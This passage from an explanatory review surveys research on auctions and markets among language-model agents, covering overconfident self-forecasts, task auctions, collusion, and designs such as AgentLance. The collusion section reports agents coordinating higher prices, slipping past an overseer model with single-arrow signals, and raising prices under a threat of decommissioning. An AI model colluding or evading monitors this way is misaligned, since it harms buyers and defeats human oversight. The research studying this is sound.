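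| GPT-5.2-pro | December 2025 | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |

The models were about equally good at the tasks, but their confidence varied widely. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated how many tokens they would need, Gemini by a factor of 31.

Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated auctions to see how these errors would affect profits. They computed each bid from the model's forecasts instead of asking the model to bid, and each model faced only a random reserve price between $0 and $1, with no rivals. A bid below the reserve price won the task at that price. Under the contract behind the bids, the model collects payment only if it succeeds, and a failure costs it $2. The bid was the price at which the model would expect to break even:

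$$b = \frac{c + 2(1-p)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the stated chance of success and $c$ is the forecast cost in dollars. Even with no running costs, GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63.2 percent gives a bid of $1.16, which is too high to win. Its actual success rate would have given a bid of about $0.48. Gemini's forecast of 92.9 percent gives a bid of only $0.15. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6 percent.

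GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a bidder that knew which tasks it could solve and avoided the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 earned $0.080 of a possible $0.260, and Gemini earned $0.303 of a possible $0.391. These profits appear to leave out the $2 penalties, so overconfidence may have paid off less than it seems. Gemini failed about a fifth of the tasks, so unless it bid much higher on those, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 per task. Payments could not have averaged more than $0.50 per task, so its profit would have been at most $0.17.

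Showing the models their track records improved their forecasts but did not raise their profits. Each model saw its success rate on the other tasks, how over- or underconfident it had been, and how far it had misjudged its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual 79.0 percent. Average profit barely changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082, because the models still could not predict well enough which tasks they would fail.

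Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live test in which the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. The operator paid the running costs and gave each task to the model whose price and stated chance of success scored best. If that model failed, another could try. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone, also with two attempts, solved 24. When the researchers repeated the test, the market solved only 23, partly because Gemini bid confidently and won tasks that it then failed. A single model that assigned the work centrally solved 27, and a market whose bidders had seen their records solved 28. The test cannot show which method is best, because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, so better tools made more difference than the choice between a market and central assignment.

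Other studies have found similar errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded on only 22 percent of tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents consistently underestimated their token use. Measuring an agent's costs works better than asking the agent to predict them. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), predictions based on the cost of a single trial run and data from earlier tasks had a correlation of 0.72 with actual costs.

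A buyer can also correct the agents' stated confidence before using it, as in the auction described in *Agora* (2026). For Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025), the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Without the correction, the auction did worse than a baseline without an auction on four of five benchmarks, but with it the auction did better on all five, by 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points. However, to make the correction, the buyer needs a central record of each agent's past performance, which removes part of the reason for using a market. Agents may also exaggerate their claims if they expect the buyer to discount them.

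### Collusion in repeated markets

Theory shows that groups of agents can profit by coordinating false bids under VCG, but the main experiments on collusion have used other kinds of market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market where both buyers and sellers make offers. Five sellers could each supply one lot of metal per round at a cost of $80, and five buyers each valued a lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade's price midway between the two. The agents in the table below used GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Each comparison of sellers with and without messages used ten sessions per condition.

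| Condition | Average price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages coordinated more in their written plans and asked for higher prices. But the price rose by less than $3, the intervals overlap, and the sellers earned less in total because they held out for prices that buyers would not pay. Dividing the profits by the average margin suggests that they made roughly 43 of 150 possible trades, compared with about 79 without messages.

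Pressure had a much clearer effect. Each seller received a message from the company's chief executive saying it would be "decommissioned" if its margins were too low, and average prices rose to about $96 even though an overseer, another model, was reading the sellers' messages. This does not prove collusion, because each seller may have independently refused to lower its price. Without this pressure, the overseer did reduce prices. After it detected strong collusion, the system limited messages to five characters, but some sellers continued with signals such as a single downward arrow.

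Agrawal and colleagues count prices above $90 as higher than competitive. That benchmark is partly a convention, since all ten traders would gain from trading at any price between $80 and $100. In the same experiment, sellers that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had an average price of $88.63, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers, and the intervals for these two averages also overlap.

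Agents can also push up prices without messages or instructions to collude. Fish and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt changed how far prices rose, according to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025, revised January 2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues studied when such collusion breaks down, using repeated price-setting instead of an auction. In each round, the sellers chose prices and then saw their own sales and profits. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025), with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition.

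For two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximized their joint profit was 1.92. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled at about 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. When one of them valued only current-round profit, the markup fell to 10 percent, because that agent had no reason to give up profit now for higher prices later. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the markup was 7 percent. When the model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level.

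With three, four and five sellers, the reported markups were 36, 11 and 3 percent. All are measured against the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. The paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers. Their final price of 1.51 was therefore about 15 percent above the competitive level, even though they never settled on a common price. The three sellers charged 2.00, the price that maximizes joint profit under the formula. Extra sellers did weaken collusion, but the reported markups overstate the effect.

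The main findings also held in a repeat with GPT-5-mini (August 2025), a more capable model. Keppo and colleagues found that it did respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions may not be dependable, though. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms chose how much to produce. A rule against collusion was unreliable there when it appeared only in the prompt, but it worked when the system enforced it.

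Neither the double-auction experiment nor the pricing experiment tests VCG, so they do not show whether agents B and C in the earlier example would discover that they can both win their hours for free by each claiming a value of 10.

### Sharing a resource in proportion to bids

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested the Kelly mechanism, a simpler way to divide a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If each cares only about the current round, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

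The agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). When prompted to maximize their profit in the current round, they moved to the equilibrium bids. In another version, they played ten rounds, and the prompt explained that everyone would save money by lowering bids together. It also suggested signalling with a low bid and punishing rivals who took advantage. Bids fell, and the agents' joint profit came close to the maximum possible. Because the prompt supplied the plan, the experiment shows only that the agents could carry out a collusive scheme, not that they would invent one.

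Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as the socially optimal outcome, but they count only the agents' profits. With equal bidders, the division of the resource stays the same and the network operator collects less. The arrangement also depends on future rounds, because if one agent keeps bidding 0.1, the other can raise its bid to about 0.35 and gain 1.2 in that round instead of 0.9.

Groups of more than two agents cooperated when each agent could see the others' bids, but not when each could see only the total. An agent can calculate its profit from the total, but it cannot tell who raised a bid, so it does not know whom to trust or punish. An operator could make this kind of collusion harder by publishing only the total.

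## Markets proposed and built for language-model agents

The bidding and collusion experiments used small markets that the researchers controlled, whereas Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider what may happen when agents for many users and companies trade at scale. They classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them for a purpose (intentional) or they emerged as people adopted agents (spontaneous), and by how much events in either the agent economy or the human economy affect the other (permeability). A test market that runs on play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead toward a spontaneous and permeable economy, in which agents simply buy and sell with ordinary money.

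Tomašev and colleagues' main worry about a permeable economy is contagion. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that trade faster than people can react could cause something similar. A completely sealed economy would be useless, though, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The researchers therefore suggest a special currency for agents as a partial barrier, with rules on how people may exchange it for ordinary money.

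### Equal budgets and Dworkin's auction

Tomašev and colleagues adapt an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described in 1981 to divide resources fairly among agents. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on their island until all the markets clear. The outcome passes the "envy test" if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. In their version, Tomašev and colleagues give every user the same budget of virtual currency, and the users' agents bid for computing, data and task slots.

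Users can also trade off one request against another. If two assistants try to book the same vacation rental for the same dates, one can give way in exchange for payment from the other in the agent currency, then spend that money later on a request that matters more to its user.

VCG assumes that an agent's gain is its value minus its payment, so the money has to be worth something outside the auction. Without that, equal budgets do not make truthful bidding the best strategy. Suppose two agents each have 10 tokens that they can use only in a second-price auction for one hour of computing. An agent loses nothing by spending its whole budget, so it can safely bid 10 whether the hour is worth a lot to its user or almost nothing. If both bid 10, the tie-break decides who wins.

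Tokens that agents can save for later auctions have value, but how much depends on what other agents will bid later, which each agent has to guess. Letting users exchange tokens for ordinary money would give the tokens a value outside the auctions. But if users can also buy tokens, richer users can buy more, and budgets are no longer equal.

Dworkin's auction charges everyone market-clearing prices, as in WALRAS, rather than VCG payments. An agent in a small market can manipulate market-clearing prices. Suppose agents X and Y have 10 tokens each and can buy any share of a block of computing and a dataset. X values all the computing at 20 and all the data at 10, while Y values them at 10 and 20. If both report their values honestly, each good costs 10 tokens, X buys all the computing and Y buys all the data.

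Now X claims to value the data at 30. The price of data rises to 12 and the price of computing falls to 8. X buys all the computing and spends its last 2 tokens on a sixth of the data, so its bundle is worth 21.7 to it instead of 20. Y's bundle falls in value from 20 to 16.7. Neither agent would swap bundles with the other, so the outcome still passes the envy test despite X's lie.

Tomašev and colleagues themselves raise a further problem, unequal skill. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and expect the advantage to grow when assistants negotiate constantly and at high speed. Equal budgets don't correct for this. In the example above, X gains because it can work out how Y will respond to a change in prices. A user with a weaker agent would be more likely to end up in Y's position, and a user with no agent couldn't spend the budget.

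### Selling a task from agent to agent

*Virtual Agent Economies* is a proposal, but several groups built working markets in 2026. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among agents with limited abilities. At every step, the agents that classify themselves as relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward. The system removes agents that run out of money and adds slightly altered copies of rich ones.

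The system sets each new agent's bid just above those of its competitors the first time the agent is eligible to act, and that bid never changes. The system therefore tries every newcomer once, and no agent can bid strategically. On a set of math problems, a population built on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent in its best run, but averaged 43.9 percent across runs. The same model working without restrictions scored 51.9 percent.

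In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let the agents set their own bids. An agent buys the current state of a task, meaning the request and the work done so far. It improves the work and sells the result to the next agent, and whoever finishes the task collects the reward. To an agent, the state is worth its expected resale price minus the cost of running the agent's model. If a finished translation earns \$1 and the last step costs \$0.01, the agent that can do the last step values the unfinished text at \$0.99. The final reward therefore pays for useful earlier work without a central planner deciding who contributed what.

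In 2020, Chang and colleagues proved that the best overall plan is an equilibrium of such a market if it uses second-price auctions and contains an exact copy of every agent. Two identical agents make the same bid, so the buyer pays the seller the full value of the state. But this leaves the buyer with no profit and no reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues also point out that no owner would want to copy its own agent, since the copy would compete with the original.

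Without copies, the two best bids differ. If they are \$0.88 and \$0.60, the buyer pays \$0.60, which is less than the seller's work is worth to it. If the seller gets only \$0.60, it may not cover its costs, and the chain can break even though the task is worth doing. If the seller gets \$0.88, the platform has to supply the other \$0.28.

Gemp and colleagues tested this with simulated translators that each handled one pair of languages. Translating from French to English cost \$0.50 directly and \$0.02 through Spanish. When each pair had only one translator, only one agent could translate a Spanish text further. It bid \$0.88, its estimate of what the text was worth. Because no one else bid, it paid nothing, and the platform had to pay the seller the full \$0.88.

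The researchers programmed the agents in the second-price markets to bid their true values, so the experiments did not test how agents might exploit the subsidy. A lone buyer could bid \$100 and pay nothing, and the platform would still owe the seller \$100. An owner who ran both the buyer and the seller under different names could keep that money, a profitable form of false-name bidding.

First-price auctions need no subsidy because the seller receives what the buyer pays. But a lone buyer learns that it can win with a bid close to zero. The agent that sold it the text then loses money on every job until it goes bankrupt. If that leaves an earlier agent with only one buyer, that buyer lowers its bid too, and the failure spreads back through the chain until no route works. The same thing happens in a second-price auction that pays the seller only the second-highest bid.

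Competition prevented the collapse. When each language pair had several translators, whose costs differed from a common base by up to 50 percent, the market found the cheapest route from French to Korean, at a total cost of 4 cents. With only two translators per pair, two of the four methods for learning to bid still performed poorly, but all the methods worked with four translators per pair.

The researchers then ran markets of language models. In one, News Market, eight publisher agents searched four separate collections of documents, and a sales agent wrote the answer. Another used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two texts, and each of its ten agents could see one paragraph. Each agent had a small neural network that learned how much to bid, rather than leaving the bids to the language model, because language models are poor judges of their own chances and costs, as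 Fradkin and Krishnan found. Another language model, the assessor, scored how relevant each agent was to the current state of the task.

The table compares the markets against a single controller that chose every step itself. Costs are in US cents per task and include the assessor's cost.

| System | News Market success | Cost | HotpotQA success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
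| Market, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Controller, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

In News Market, the small model performed nearly as well as the large one at about a tenth of the cost. However, the bidders had learned from earlier tasks while the controller worked from a prompt, so some of the improvement may come from training rather than the market. On HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than a controller using the same model, and it cost eight times as much. The assessor accounted for nearly all of that cost, which conflicts with the design's aim of working without a center.

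The results also depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. Mirror descent, the method that succeeded in News Market, lowers an agent's bids after a win and raises them after a loss. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the market solved only 40.0 percent of the tasks, fewer than the cheap controller. PPO compared each profit with the agent's past average. When competition increased and an agent tried a higher bid but still lost, its profit of zero was below average, so PPO lowered its later bids when it should have raised them.

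PPO worked in a market for math problems, where agents bid either to improve a solution or to submit it. The market reached 74.8 percent accuracy with 0.28 revisions per problem, while a prompted controller reached 72.6 percent with 0.24. Gemp and colleagues have not yet tested whether these markets can withstand collusion or malicious bids.

### How much does bid shading cost?

Gemp and colleagues gave up truthfulness to avoid subsidies. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that giving up truthfulness usually sacrifices little. In their market, agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The winner pays its bid to the platform and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer.

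First-price auctions have two practical advantages. The winner pays its own bid, so it can check the price, whereas in a second-price auction it has to trust the platform's report of the runner-up's bid. An agent that bids below its value also can't lose money on average, however badly it predicts its rivals' bids.

In a first-price auction, bid shading can send a prompt to an agent that values it less. Suppose A always values a prompt at 10, while B values it at 6 one time in ten and at zero otherwise. A second-price auction always gives the prompt to A. In a first-price auction, A can usually win with a bid of zero, so it has little reason to bid high for the rare occasions when B wants the prompt. In equilibrium, A bids zero five times in six and never more than 1. When B does want the prompt, it wins about nine times in ten, and the market loses 4 in value each time B wins.

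The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss as the social welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. Earlier work proved that this ratio is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, for a first-price auction of one item, whatever the agents' values are. If the values are statistically independent, the lower bound rises to 86.5 percent.

Trivedi and colleagues improve on the 63 percent for markets in which the best agent has a serious competitor. Suppose at least two agents always value a prompt at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the average top value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that level, and since agents do not bid more than their values, welfare must be at least that high too. The general guarantee then applies to whatever value lies above the floor, which gives

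$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee is about 82 percent. In the example, if B always valued the prompt at 6, A would have to bid about 6 and would always win.

The condition is strict because the competitor must be present for every prompt. If two agents reach 90 percent of the average top value on only 90 percent of prompts, the guarantee falls back to 63 percent. With four such agents it is 74 percent, and with sixteen it is 84 percent. A platform can help by entering its own model and bidding that model's true value, but agents then have to trust the platform to bid honestly.

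Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 models for more than 30,000 prompts. They used each model's record on similar prompts to estimate its chance of answering correctly, subtracted a cost based on its size, and computed equilibrium bids. The auction achieved 99.2 percent of the best possible welfare. To search for a bad equilibrium, they also had bidders choose, among bids nearly as profitable as the best one, the bid that reduced welfare most, and the auction still achieved 98.8 percent. Always using the single best model achieved 78.1 percent, and choosing the best model for each of 20 types of prompt achieved 89.4 percent.

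Honest second-price bids would reach 100 percent here by definition, so truthfulness could have added only about 1 percentage point. Truthfulness would matter more in a thin market. When one strong general model competed with three weak or specialized ones, the bad equilibrium lost 5.1 percent of the welfare. Replacing one of the three with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8 percent.

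These figures assume that agents know their own values for each prompt and bid as the equilibrium requires, and no language model placed a bid in the simulation. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in simple first-price auctions, but it knew exactly what the item was worth. The News Market results are less reassuring, since changing only the learning method moved the success rate from 73 to 40 percent. Bidders in second-price auctions do not have to learn how far below their value to bid, but they still have to work out what a task is worth to them.

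### Truthful payments in a labor market

*Markets Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLance, a system in which agents compete repeatedly for tasks. Each agent knows its own costs and keeps notes on its bidding strategy. An allocator picks the winner from the bids and a public record of each agent's past work, and a VCG-style rule, intended to encourage truthful bids, sets the payment. The winner of a complex task can divide it up and hire subcontractors through the same kind of auction.

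Liu and colleagues argue that central planners become a bottleneck, need cost information that agents keep private, and are easy to manipulate. When a central language model assigned the work, inserting a single preference nearly doubled the favored agent's share of the tasks.

Agents in AgentLance estimate only their costs, and a central model estimates the value of their work, according to Gemp and colleagues. This avoids the problem of agents exaggerating their chances of success. In the earlier example of a task that can fail, agent 1 had a cost of 3 and a score of 6, and agent 2 had a score of 5. Agent 1 wins with any bid below 4, and a VCG auction pays it 4 for any of those bids, so it gains nothing by overstating its cost. But if the allocator wrongly estimates agent 2's success rate at 80 percent instead of 60, agent 2 scores 7 and wins, and honest bids cannot correct the error.

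AgentLance did better than single models, central planners and other markets on math, coding, knowledge questions and tasks that required agents to act. It assigned agents work that suited their specialties, and it gave more work to cheaper agents when the researchers gave cost more weight. The tests covered the whole system, including reputation and subcontracting, so they do not show how much the truthful payments contributed.

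*Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Li, Li, Liu and colleagues), proposed a market that also used reputation and subcontracting. It added a patent system, in which an agent that solved a task could sell other agents licenses to use what it had learned. In simulations, this market completed more tasks than a central planner, and the patents lowered the total cost.

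Reputation and subcontracting complicate the case for honest bidding. A good record helps an agent win later tasks, so a newcomer may gain by bidding below its cost to build that record, even if honest bidding would be its best policy in a single auction. A contractor that plans to subcontract also has to predict what the work will cost before it holds its own auction.

Profits along the chain can also distort the result. Suppose a subcontractor can do a job for 3, but the contractor must pay it 4 because that is the next-cheapest subcontractor's price. The contractor's honest bid is at least 4, so the contractor loses to a rival that can do the whole job for 3.5. The job costs 0.5 more than necessary even though every agent bid honestly.

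Liu and colleagues also found that agents misjudged their own costs and made poor bids despite the VCG-style payments. Correcting these errors in controlled experiments improved the market's results further.
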